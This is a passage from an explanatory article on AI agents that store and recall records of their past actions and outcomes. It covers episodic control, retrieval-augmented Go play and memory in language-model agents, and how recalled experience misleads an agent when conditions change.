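# Agents That Reuse Stored Actions and Outcomes, and How Recalled Experience Misleads Them When Conditions Change

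## How an agent stores and recalls what it did

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its situation, takes an action and then observes the result. Many agents act only on rules that a programmer wrote, or on what a model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some agents also record each situation they meet, what they do and how it turns out. When a new situation arises, they look up similar ones before choosing an action. The collection of records is called the memory store, and looking up records is called retrieval or recall.

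The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people choose under uncertainty, at least in part, by how each act performed in similar past cases. Their later book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, traces the idea to David Hume: "From causes which appear similar we expect similar effects." It has since become a common way to build agents around large language models, where the model picks each action, such as calling a tool or typing a command. Retraining a large model is expensive, so builders often leave its weights unchanged and store what the agent learns on the job as records. These records are useful as long as the past resembles the present in the respects that matter, but they can mislead the agent when conditions change.

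### A van, a bridge and a tunnel

Suppose a van makes one delivery across a river every day, and an agent chooses between the bridge and the tunnel. Before each trip it reads two numbers: rain, from 0 (dry) to 1 (downpour), and traffic, from 0 (empty streets) to 1 (a jam). Afterwards it notes the minutes taken. After six days its store looks like this:

| Day | Rain | Traffic | Route | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
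| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | bridge | 21 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | tunnel | 27 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | bridge | 38 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | tunnel | 29 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | tunnel | 31 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | bridge | 22 |

Each row is a behavioural trace that records a situation, the action taken in it and the outcome, with the day as metadata. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard names for these parts in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. The situation is a state, *s*. A policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s*. Following a policy through a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and each step earns a reward. The return is the sum of those rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count for less. A delivery here is a single step, and fewer minutes are better, so its return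 is minus the number of minutes, which is −38 for day 3.

Systems differ in what they record as the outcome. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent for research tasks on the web, stores the state, the action and a reward. *Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) also stores the state that followed. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026), a module that checks memories against fresh observations, stores the observed result without a score. If the dispatcher redefines what counts as late, an agent can rescore its whole history only if it recorded times such as "38 minutes" rather than just "on time".

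On day 7, rain is 0.8 and traffic is 0.8. No row matches exactly, so the agent treats each situation as a point with two coordinates and computes the straight-line distances between them. Day 3 is nearest, at 0.10, followed by day 5 at 0.14 and day 4 at 0.22. Day 2 is next but much farther away, at 0.70. The agent takes the *k* closest records, here with *k* = 3, which is called nearest-neighbour retrieval.

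One of the three retrieved trips used the bridge and took 38 minutes. The other two used the tunnel and averaged 30, so the agent takes the tunnel. It arrives after 33 minutes and completes the cycle by adding a row: day 7, rain 0.8, traffic 0.8, tunnel, 33. If the same conditions return on day 8, the nearest records will be days 7, 3 and 5. Day 4 will no longer be retrieved, and the tunnel's average will be 32. The agent will have slightly more information about the tunnel in the rain but no more about the bridge.

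Real situations rarely come as two numbers. When the situation is text, such as a web page or a customer's message, a separate trained network turns it into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. The network is built so that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. According to *MemRL* (2026), which proposes learning the retrieval rule, earlier agents with memory mostly use a fixed rule based on a measure like this. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) describes a typical set-up for mathematics problems, in which the program encodes the new problem, finds the three stored problems with the highest cosine similarity, and pastes their statements, key steps and answers into the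 model's prompt, optionally with a tag for the reward each one earned.

Averaging the retrieved minutes is only one way to get from records to a choice. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model every remembered case counts, weighted by its similarity to the present problem. For a present problem *p* and a memory *M* of cases (*q*, *a*, *r*), each made up of a past problem, an act and a result, the value of an act is

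$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r),$$

where *s* is similarity, between 0 and 1, and *u* is the utility of the result. An act with no cases scores zero, so the zero point of the utility scale decides whether the agent tries anything new. If the van's utility is minus the minutes, every route it has driven scores below zero and an untried ferry would win. If the utility is 60 minus the minutes, every driven route so far scores above zero and the ferry never gets its turn. A language model does no such sum. It reads the retrieved records as text and produces an action, and how closely it copies them is a matter for experiment.

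### The memory loop

The cycle of day 7 fits into two equations. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, gives a version that, without its term for the agent's current goals, comes to

$$a_t=\pi_\theta\big(x_t,\;R(M_t,x_t)\big)$$

$$M_{t+1}=W\big(M_t,\;x_t,\;a_t,\;y_t\big).$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*, and the function *R* retrieves relevant records from the store *M*. The policy, with weights θ, uses the input and these records to choose an action *a*. The environment returns an outcome *y*, which includes the agent's observation and any reward. The function *W* then writes the input, action and outcome to the store so that they are available at the next step.

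The van's *W* only appends a row, while Du's version also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. Many systems store an abstraction, such as the rule "in heavy rain, take the tunnel", instead of the trips behind it. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as moving toward such abstractions, from keeping raw trajectories, through critiquing single trajectories, to drawing rules from many. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some agents run *R* once, at the start of a task, and others run it at every step.

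The weights θ have no time index. Nothing in the two lines alters them, and yet the agent's behaviour can change from one day to the next. Had the record for day 3 read 25 minutes instead of 38, the same program would have driven over the bridge on day 7. Zhou and colleagues write the combined policy of retrieval rule and language model as

$$\pi(a\mid s,M)=\sum_{c\in M}\mu(c\mid s,M)\;p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a\mid s,c),$$

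where μ is the probability of retrieving record *c* and the last term is the probability that the model, shown that record, takes action *a*. Say the model picks the tunnel 90% of the time when it sees a slow bridge crossing and 20% of the time when it sees a fast one. If retrieval turns up each sort half the time, the agent takes the tunnel with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Once enough slow crossings have piled up that retrieval returns one 80% of the time, the figure is 0.76. The model's own tendencies are the same in both cases.

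Wang calls the result the agent's effective policy. It depends on both the model and its store, so two copies of one model with different stores are, for practical purposes, different agents. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, adding stored cases without changing the language model raised accuracy by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those the cases came from. *Memento-Skills* (2026) applies the same principle to a library of written procedures, which the agent revises after failures while the model stays frozen.

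Wang also proves that the effective policy converges to the best one as the store covers the possible situations more densely. The proof assumes a decision process in which the reward function and the rule for what actions lead to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover changes such as a bridge closing for repairs.

### What does not count as a behavioural trace

Agents also store much else, nearly all of which the literature calls "memory". Facts are the most common kind. "The tunnel is closed to vehicles over four metres" is useful to the van's agent, but it doesn't record anything the agent did. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes knowledge memory, which holds facts and rules, from experience memory, which holds the agent's interactions and their outcomes. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction between factual and experiential memory. Unlike a wrong fact, which misinforms the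 agent about the world, a misleading trace recommends an action that appears to have worked before.

A stored state describes only the situation the agent was in. For example, a log that reads "day 3: rain 0.8, traffic 0.7" leaves out the route taken and how long the trip took. Hu and colleagues describe simply accumulating observations as the minimal form of memory. *R2D2*, an agent that operates websites, builds a map of the pages it has visited and separately keeps lessons from its past mistakes. The map helps it navigate a site, but only the lessons contain information about which choices worked.

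Replay data is the most likely source of confusion, because it can have exactly the same format as a behavioural trace. Many reinforcement-learning programs append each state, action, reward and next state to a replay buffer, and Levine and colleagues describe how the program then trains an updated policy on samples from that buffer. The program reads a replay buffer during training, whereas an agent reads a memory store as it acts. Deleting the buffer just before the agent acts therefore doesn't change the next action, because the buffer has already influenced the weights, but deleting a memory store may well change it. Memento has both a case bank that the agent consults as it acts and a replay buffer from which the program trains the part that selects cases. The name alone doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since R2D2 uses the term "replay buffer" for a store that the agent draws on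 while it works.

### Four ways in which conditions can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the records and those in which the agent uses them. To see where one can enter, it helps to write down what generates a trajectory. In Levine and colleagues' notation its probability is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

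Here *d*₀ gives the probability of each starting situation, π is the policy that chooses actions, *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and *r* is the reward function that scores the result. Any of the four can change between when the agent stores an experience and when it recalls it.

The agent may meet different situations, which changes *d*₀. The van's agent collected its records in a mild spring and now faces ice. Every row in the table is still true, but even the closest records are now far from the current situation, and nearest-neighbour retrieval returns three records however far away they are.

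Actions may have different effects, which is a change in *T*. Repairs close a lane on the bridge, and a crossing that took 22 minutes in light traffic now takes 35 in the same light traffic. Yin and Du give an exact test for when this affects a record. Let *Q* be the distribution of outcomes that the environment returns for a given situation and action. A record made at time *t*ᵢ is out of date at time *t* if

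$$Q_{t_i}(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\neq Q_t(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The test compares distributions, so one slow trip is not enough to show that conditions have changed. The van may just have been delayed at a junction by chance.

The criterion for success may change, which changes *r*. The tunnel introduces a toll, and the firm starts judging trips by cost as well as time. The van still gets through in 29 minutes, but that is no longer the better result. Yin and Du call this implicit drift, and they call a changed effect explicit drift. Implicit drift is harder to notice because the trip itself looks the same.

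Finally, the acting policy may have changed. Suppose the first hundred records came from a driver who used the tunnel only when the bridge was jammed. Those records describe the tunnel only on bad days, so they lack trips that an agent considering the tunnel every day would need. Levine and colleagues cite a result for policies trained by imitation that indicates how large the effect of such gaps can be. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations its training data covers, over a task of *H* steps. The best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with *H*²ε, because one error can carry it into situations the data never covered. If the training data comes from the situations the policy itself gets into, the bound grows only with *H*ε. For ε = 0.01 and *H* = 100, ignoring a constant, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one. The result concerns training,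 not retrieval, but a store filled by one policy and consulted by another likewise lacks records of some situations the second policy gets into.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, would not count this last case. They reserve the term for changes in the mechanisms that generate the interaction and explicitly exclude differences that arise because a policy has learned. That restriction is sensible for judging whether a method withstands changes in its environment, but it suits agents with memory less well. Each new record can alter the effective policy, so the store contains the choices of many earlier versions of the agent even if the environment has not changed. Their list also includes the observation mechanism, which the trajectory formula lacks. If someone recalibrates the van's rain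 sensor, the same weather produces a different number and retrieval returns different neighbours.

Wibowo and colleagues' focus on mechanisms also helps avoid the common mistake of treating every change in readings as a shift. Rush hour changes the traffic reading every morning, but it isn't a shift because journey times still depend on traffic in the same way. A closed lane is a shift because it changes how journey times depend on traffic.

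Similarity search does little to prevent these problems. After the repairs begin, a record of crossing the bridge the week before in the same weather still matches just as closely. The same is true after the toll starts and after one policy replaces another. *MoM* (2026) notes that "relevance does not imply validity" and proposes a store that withholds superseded records.

### When memory makes an agent worse

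Negative transfer occurs when an agent does worse with retrieved memory than the same agent would do on the same tasks without it. Poor results after a shift are not enough to show this, since snow that slows both routes will make the van late with or without its records. Suppose the van averaged 30 minutes with its store and would have averaged 34 without it, and that its average with the store rises to 40 in the snow. Memory still saves three minutes if the van would average 43 in the snow with an empty store, but there is negative transfer if it would average 37, because the records then add three minutes.

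Researchers apply the comparison task by task as well as on average. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, collects cases that the agent solved without memory and failed with it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, turn such cases into a rate. They run the agent three times on each task *i* without memory and take the majority outcome, *B*ᵢ, as the reference. With *M*ᵢ,ₜ as the outcome of trial *t* with memory, and 1 standing for success, they define

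$$\text{Gain}=\Pr(M_{i,t}=1\mid B_i=0),\qquad \text{Regression}=\Pr(M_{i,t}=0\mid B_i=1).$$

An average score can hide Regression. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory. If adding memory produces a Gain of 60% and a Regression of 10%, the agent solves 12 of the 20 tasks it used to fail and fails 8 of the 80 it used to solve, so its score rises from 80 to 84. ExpeL, a method that distils past trajectories into a list of rules, showed a similar pattern in Lee and colleagues' tests. It raised the average over eight sets of tasks from 79.5 to 80.3, but the score fell from 56.3 to 51.0 on one set of Minecraft crafting tasks and from 86.8 to 82.5 on retail customer service. Neither drop is certain, because there were only three trials each and scores varied by several points between trials.

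That uncertainty affects Regression too, because language-model agents can behave differently from one run to the next. When Lee and colleagues reran the memory-free agent, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had been counted as solving. A Regression of 10% is therefore about what chance would produce, and only the excess over the rerun's failure rate suggests that memory did harm. They also had a language model examine 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. The model traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed, and found no link to memory in the rest.

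On a benchmark, a researcher can make the comparison easily by resetting the task and running it again. The van's owners cannot repeat a trip under the same conditions, so they would need a simulator, or they could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the agent may consult its store, and compare the two sets of days.

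## What recording actions and outcomes lets an agent do

Records help an agent most when it has little experience. A neural network that learns from rewards changes its weights in small steps, so it may have to find a good move by chance many times before it makes that move reliably. An agent that records the move and its result can repeat it the next time the situation comes up. This approach is called episodic control in reinforcement learning, and it is much older than agents built on language models.

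### Repeating the best attempt so far

In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan argued that memories of single events are useful to an animal because statistics over many events, though they carry more information, are hard to use. Even an animal with a full model of its surroundings has to search a branching tree of actions and consequences, and it makes errors when it cuts the search short. Their episodic controller doesn't search. It stores a sequence of actions that ends in a larger reward than expected, and when it next reaches a state in that sequence, it repeats the actions that followed. If several stored sequences pass through the state, it follows the one that earned the most.

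Lengyel and Dayan simulated this in randomly generated decision trees, where each action leads by chance to one of several further states and the rewards come at the end. After a few tries of each action, the episodic controller earned more than a controller that searched a model but made errors in its calculations. The episodic controller hardly improved with more experience, but its lead lasted longer in more complex trees. Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the calculation errors by hand, so we can't infer from the simulations how long the lead would last in a real task.

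Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into a program that plays video games. It keeps a table, *Q*ᴱᶜ, with an entry for each state and action. When a game ends, the program works backwards through it and computes the return *R* that followed each action. If the state and action have no entry yet, it stores *R*. Otherwise it keeps the larger of the old entry and *R*:

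$$Q^{\mathrm{EC}}(s,a)\leftarrow\max\{Q^{\mathrm{EC}}(s,a),\,R\}.$$

Each entry is therefore the highest return the program has ever had after taking that action in that state. For a state without an entry, the program averages over the *k* nearest states in which it took the action:

$$\widehat{Q^{\mathrm{EC}}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q^{\mathrm{EC}}(s^{(i)},a).$$

It then takes the action with the highest value, except for one step in 200, when it acts at random.

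On day 7 of the van's deliveries, with rain and traffic both at 0.8, the agent looked up the three nearest trips of any kind and chose the tunnel. The formula above uses the three nearest trips for each route and would have sent the van over the bridge. The van had crossed the bridge only three times, once in heavy rain and twice in dry weather and light traffic, and the formula weights all three crossings equally. The bridge therefore averages (38 + 22 + 21) / 3 = 27 minutes, and the tunnel averages (31 + 29 + 27) / 3 = 29.

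*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) gives closer neighbours more weight. A neighbour at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to 1 / (*d*² + 0.001), so the rainy crossing on day 3 counts for 97% of the bridge's estimate. The estimates become 37.5 minutes for the bridge and 30.3 for the tunnel, and the van takes the tunnel after all. The possible error in such an average depends on how sharply outcomes change between a situation and its neighbours.

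### Why it learns quickly

Pritzel and colleagues list three reasons why neural networks learn slowly from rewards. Training has to proceed in small steps, because a large correction for one situation damages what the network has learned about others. Where rewards are rare, the network has too few examples to predict them well. And the usual method, Q-learning, updates the value of each state from the estimate for the next state, so the effect of a reward spreads back one step at a time. If a reward arrives after 50 moves, it may take many updates before the value of the first move reflects it. Blundell and colleagues' program instead writes the return into all 50 entries as soon as the game ends.

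Early in training, the program outscored every network-based method that Blundell and colleagues compared it with, on all five Atari games they tried. Some of this was literal repetition, since 10% to 60% of the situations it met, depending on the game, exactly matched a stored one. But it also learned fast in Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes where fewer than 0.1% of situations were exact matches. On a level where it had to collect apples and avoid lemons, it needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that A3C, a standard method for training a network, took over 40 million to match. On another level, with one apple and three lemons at the ends of a maze, the program's average score rose above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while A3C's never did.

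The advantage fades as the agent gains experience. Pritzel and colleagues tested both episodic methods on 57 Atari games against a network with prioritised replay, which trains more often on the most informative stored transitions. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play.

| Frames of play | Pritzel and colleagues | Blundell and colleagues | Prioritised replay |
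|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% |

Forty million frames is about 185 hours of play. Part of the gap between the two episodic methods probably comes from how they measure similarity. Blundell and colleagues' version compares compressed screen images, so a changed score display can make two otherwise identical situations look less similar. Pritzel and colleagues train the embedding on rewards, so it can learn to pick out the few pixels that determine an action's value.

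### When the best result was luck

Blundell and colleagues say that their update is "not suited to rational action selection in stochastic environments", in which the same action can turn out differently by chance. Suppose that, in given weather and traffic, the bridge takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, when an accident blocks it. The bridge then takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes on average, so the tunnel, which always takes 25, is faster on average.

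The van's first quick crossing sets the bridge's entry to −20, above the tunnel's −25, and no number of hour-long crossings can lower it afterward. The probability of at least one quick crossing in three is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. If the van's first crossing is slow, it will switch to the tunnel, but an occasional exploratory trip over the bridge will eventually take 20 minutes, and the van will then return to the bridge permanently. From then on it spends an average of three minutes a day more than it would in the tunnel. The entry would also stay at −20 if the bridge became permanently slower.

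An agent that averages its returns ends up with −28 for the bridge and takes the tunnel. It can also be wrong early on. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that its first five crossings are all quick, and the average then favours the bridge. But as the agent keeps using the bridge, it records slow crossings that correct the average.

Storing the highest return makes sense when chance plays no part. Two returns for the same state and action then differ only because the agent acted differently afterwards, and it can get the higher one again by repeating what it did. An average would include the returns from poor actions it took later in an episode while still learning. This may be why Blundell and colleagues got worse results in early experiments when they stored each return without taking the maximum. Taking the maximum matters only when the agent revisits exactly the same state. In Labyrinth that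 almost never happened, so nearly every entry was a single return and the value of a new state was an average over its neighbours.

Pritzel and colleagues replace the maximum with a running average. Each new return *R* moves the stored value *Q* by a fraction α of the difference:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(R-Q).$$

A smaller α makes the estimate steadier but slower to adapt. According to *MemRL*, which updates its records in the same way, the variance of such an average settles at no more than α / (2 − α) times the variance of a single outcome. Crossing times on the bridge have a standard deviation of 16 minutes. With α = 0.1, the estimate varies around 28 minutes with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so it sometimes falls below the tunnel's 25. With α = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 minutes. But if the bridge became permanently slower, the estimate would need about 69 more crossings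 to get halfway to the new value, compared with 7 for α = 0.1.

Le, George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, tested these methods on classic control problems with added noise. In some runs they perturbed the rewards, and in others the agent had an even chance of observing its old state instead of its new one after acting. Blundell and colleagues' method learned quickly when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, but never fully solved it. Le and colleagues also held an agent's behaviour fixed and compared the stored value of the starting state with its true value. Their averaging rule converged on the true value despite noisy rewards, while the maximum stayed too high.

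Averaging alone was not enough. Pritzel and colleagues' agent also averages, but it failed on the harder problems, as did the highest-return method. An agent that misreads its state half the time files many outcomes under the wrong state, and no way of combining them can correct that. Le and colleagues index their memory by a summary of the whole trajectory so far, which reduces the effect of single misreadings. Their memory still performed badly on its own in these tests and did well only when combined with a trained network.

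*Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that its method finds the best policy when the environment is deterministic. For random environments, it gives only a bound that depends on how random they are. The method also computes two independent estimates of each value, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the largest true value. *Learning From Failures* (2026) observes that episodic methods favour high-value trajectories and overlook the many low-value events of early training.

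### What the agent did next

A return counts everything that happened after the action, including the agent's own later choices. Ignoring accidents, suppose the van has a second customer across the river. The bridge takes 20 minutes, and the rest of the trip takes 30 minutes by the high street or 12 by the ring road. The tunnel takes 25 minutes and comes out 20 minutes from the customer. The previous driver always used the high street, so the store lists the bridge at 50 minutes and the tunnel at 45. Under a new policy that prefers the ring road, the bridge route would take only 32 minutes. The records still favour the tunnel, even though both are correct and neither road has changed.

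The highest-return rule can err in the other direction. If the old driver once tried the ring road, the table lists the bridge at 32 minutes. An agent that crosses the bridge because of that entry but then turns into the high street will take 50 minutes, since the entry is right only if the agent also repeats the rest of the recorded trip.

*Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021) compares stored returns with the true value of the agent's current policy. The stored returns understate what the agent can now do because they come from earlier, worse versions of the policy. They were still more realistic than the trained network's estimates, which were too high, and the method uses them as a cautious reference to lower those estimates.

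Pritzel and colleagues reduce the dependence on later behaviour by recording the actual rewards for only *N* steps and adding the agent's best estimate for what follows:

$$Q^{(N)}(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}r_{t+N-1}+\gamma^{N}\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+N},a').$$

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards. If the van has recorded the ring road on other trips, then with *N* = 1 and no discount it stores its next bridge crossing as 20 + 12 = 32 minutes, even if it takes the high street again that day. The last term is an estimate and may be wrong. Pritzel and colleagues used *N* = 100, about seven seconds of play, so most of what they stored was still reward the agent had actually received.

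### Fifty million positions of Go

In all these methods, the designer decides in advance that a stored return measures the value of an action. Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, instead had a network learn how to use the records it retrieves. They chose 9×9 Go, which has about 10³⁸ possible games, so an agent can rarely expect to find its exact position in a store outside the opening.

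Humphreys and colleagues stored about 50 million Go positions, a random 15% of those from 3.5 million games that a strong program played against itself. With each position they stored the next ten moves, the winner and the final board. To find similar positions, they trained a first network, without retrieval, to predict moves and results, and used its internal activations, compressed to 512 numbers, as the embedding. Comparing boards stone by stone would be useless because one stone can decide a game.

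To choose a move, the program looks up the nearest stored positions, typically ten. A second network processes each of them together with the current position, and the program adds up the outputs. The main network then predicts the next moves and the winner from this sum and its own encoding of the board. It has to learn from examples when a stored position is relevant and whether its moves, result or final board is useful, because the program has no built-in rule that a move from a similar position is a good one.

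If the network can retrieve during training the same game it is learning to predict, the record contains the answer, and the network learns to rely too much on retrieved records. To prevent this, Humphreys and colleagues split the games into two halves and always retrieved from the half that did not contain the current game.

Their baseline was a network of the same design that received zeros in place of neighbours. Retrieval improved predictions of both moves and winners throughout the game and for networks of every size they tried. The program also improved when they trained it with half the store and then gave it the full one. When they cut the store to about half a million positions, 1% of its full size, its predictions became worse than the baseline's, probably because the network had learned to rely on close neighbours and the smaller store could supply only distant ones. This resembles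 negative transfer, although the strict definition compares an agent with itself, and the baseline here was a separately trained network.

### Playing against a different opponent

Those tests used positions from the same kind of games as the store. Humphreys and colleagues then had the program play Pachi, an established Go program that can play above strong amateur level on a small board. Pachi chose the first six moves of every game to add variety. The positions in these games were markedly farther from their nearest stored neighbours than ordinary test positions.

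In this match the situations were different. The effects of actions were different too, because the opponent's replies are part of the player's environment. For example, the ten moves stored with a neighbour include replies that Pachi might not make. The rules and the definition of a win stayed the same.

The program normally chooses its moves by tree search, simulating many possible continuations before it plays. With 200 simulations per move, the version with retrieval won clearly more games against Pachi than the baseline. Humphreys and colleagues also tested the raw policy, which plays from the network's first prediction without searching, and found that retrieval helped only a little.

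They then added about 600,000 positions from the program's own games against Pachi to the store, enlarging it by little more than 1%. The nearest neighbours became more similar and the program won more often, with or without search, although nobody had retrained the network. With search, the program did less well when the store held only the Pachi games than when it held both collections, so the new records were no substitute for the large general store. The gain depended on having many recorded games against one unchanging opponent, which an agent that meets a new opponent every day would not have.

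In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the retrieved positions with random ones. The raw policy became worse than the baseline, while the program with search also got worse but still beat it. Humphreys and colleagues take this to suggest that the network had learned something from its neighbours during training and kept it even when the neighbours were useless.

They suggest that search is more robust when neighbours are poor, which is plausible given how it works. If an irrelevant neighbour makes a bad move look attractive, the raw policy is likely to play it. Tree search follows the move through likely replies, and if the resulting positions look bad, it spends its remaining simulations on other moves. It then plays the move it has explored most. However, the search starts from a reading of the board that already includes the neighbours and uses the same network to judge each continuation,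 so it is not an independent check.

### Training on bad neighbours

Humphreys and colleagues used three methods to try to prepare the network for poor neighbours. Neighbour dropout blanked out a random number of the retrieved positions in each training example, anywhere from none to all. Neighbour randomisation picked positions in the same way but replaced them with neighbours retrieved for some other board. Neighbour regularisation added a penalty to the training objective that pushed the network's summary of the neighbours towards what it could predict from the current board alone.

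They then removed the techniques to see which ones mattered. Without randomisation, the raw policy with retrieval did significantly worse against Pachi than the baseline with no retrieval. Dropout and regularisation had no significant effect. With enough search, the program played well even without these techniques.

Randomisation works where dropout does not, probably because a blank neighbour is obviously missing, whereas a neighbour from another game looks like any other record. The network has to compare it with the current board to detect that it is irrelevant. An agent in use has to make the same comparison whenever nothing in its store is close. Even with all three training techniques, the network's raw policy fell below the baseline in the random-neighbour test.

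Randomisation also prepares the network for only one kind of bad record, the irrelevant neighbour. In these experiments White received 5.5 points as compensation for moving second. If a tournament raised that to 7.5, a game that Black had won by 1.5 points would become a loss by half a point. The stored position would match just as well as before but would still be labelled a win for Black, and learning to ignore irrelevant neighbours would not teach the network to ignore it.

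### Prescribed and learned recall

*Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) also trains the retrieval. A separate network forms the query, and a training penalty called an information bottleneck discourages the agent from using retrieved information unless it helps enough to outweigh the penalty. The tests used 40 instruction-following tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, with 50,000 stored trajectories per task. An agent without retrieval succeeded 32% of the time. Retrieving from the same task raised this to 48%, and retrieving from all tasks raised it to 55%. Without the bottleneck, retrieving from all tasks gave only 47%, so records from other tasks seem to have helped only when the agent had some reason to be selective.

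Anyone can check a prescribed rule. The van took the bridge because 27 is less than 29, and it is easy to see which record to correct. A trained network's choice can't be checked this way. But a fixed rule treats poor matches as evidence whether or not they are relevant, while a trained network can learn to discount them if its training included similar ones.

Later work has brought language models into both approaches. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Episodic Control*, keep a prescribed rule but change what the agent compares and when. A language model first rewrites each observation as a description that spells out what matters for the task, and the agent searches for similar descriptions. On 300 test states, the nearest record had the same best action more than 95% of the time. A second prompt asks the language model whether the state is critical, which Yang and colleagues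 define by the gap between the best and worst available actions:

$$\Delta(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

If the model estimates that the gap is large, the agent repeats the action in the nearest record. Otherwise, a language model chooses the action based on the current state and a map of what the agent has explored.

The agent learned a text version of BabyAI's door-unlocking task to 95% success within 70,000 frames, while a language model trained directly on the rewards reached 1%. On a simpler navigation task, the trained model was ahead, 91% to 84%. The most useful comparison for judging the value of recall is between two agents that Yang and colleagues gave identical stores. The agent that consulted its store at every step did worse on all three tasks than the one that consulted it only in critical states, with by far the largest gap on unlocking doors. When they introduced unfamiliar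 types of object, the agent's success rate changed by at most seven points on any task, and on one it rose. That test changes the situations but not the effects of actions. The agent still uses the 2016 update rule, which keeps the highest return, so it too would settle on the bridge if outcomes were random.

MemRL drops the highest-return rule and attaches the running average to the record itself, as an estimate of how well tasks go when that record is in the language model's prompt. The agent first finds records that are similar enough to the current task, then ranks them by both similarity and past usefulness. Weighting the two equally worked best. A record that keeps appearing before failures drops in the ranking, which cannot happen under the highest-return rule. But when several records share a prompt, their estimates all get the same update, so a useless record can rise along with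 a useful one. The proof that the estimates stabilize assumes that the mix of tasks never changes.

On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, *MemRL* improved results much more on tasks the agent had already attempted than on new ones. After ten rounds on the same tasks, *MemRL*, which estimates how useful each stored memory is, solved 59.5%, compared with 48.5% without memory and 47.5% with retrieval by similarity alone. An earlier system without such estimates solved 57.8%, so the estimates can't account for most of the gain. On programming tasks the agent had not seen before, *MemRL* solved 50.8%, only 2.3 points more than without memory.

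*COUNTERMEM* (2026) lets an agent choose not to use its memory. The language model first drafts an action without seeing any records. A small trained policy then uses a few numbers for each retrieved record, including how relevant it is, how often it has helped and whether it still seems valid, to choose the next step. The agent either carries out the draft unchanged or gives the model one record and has it revise the draft.

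## How language-model agents follow recalled behaviour

Many agents always have their records in the prompt when they write a draft. EHRAgent, for example, answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code. Its prompt contains four earlier questions, each with the code the agent wrote for it, followed by the new question. The model continues this text, and the most natural continuation is similar code.

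Researchers call this use of prompt examples "in-context learning". *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model specifically to use whole trajectories in its prompt. Models without that training also copy from their prompts, and research on their inner workings partly explains why.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), they learn a simple copying pattern early in training, in which the model raises the probability of a token when the token that came before it earlier reappears. If a recalled trajectory contains "open drawer 2" and the model has just written "open drawer", this pattern makes "2" more likely, whether or not drawer 2 holds what the agent needs now.

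Induction heads produce this pattern by looking back for the earlier A and promoting the token after it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes them as a central copying mechanism, but other components also contribute. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), disabling the strongest induction head in small models changed how well the models completed copied sequences, but disabling another component in the same layer had a similar or larger effect.

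Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found further attention heads that copy whole words and their meanings. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. An agent might therefore repeat the substance of a recalled plan in different words. The experiments used copying and translation tasks, so they make this plausible in agents but do not demonstrate it.

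### Trajectories, reflections, rules and workflows

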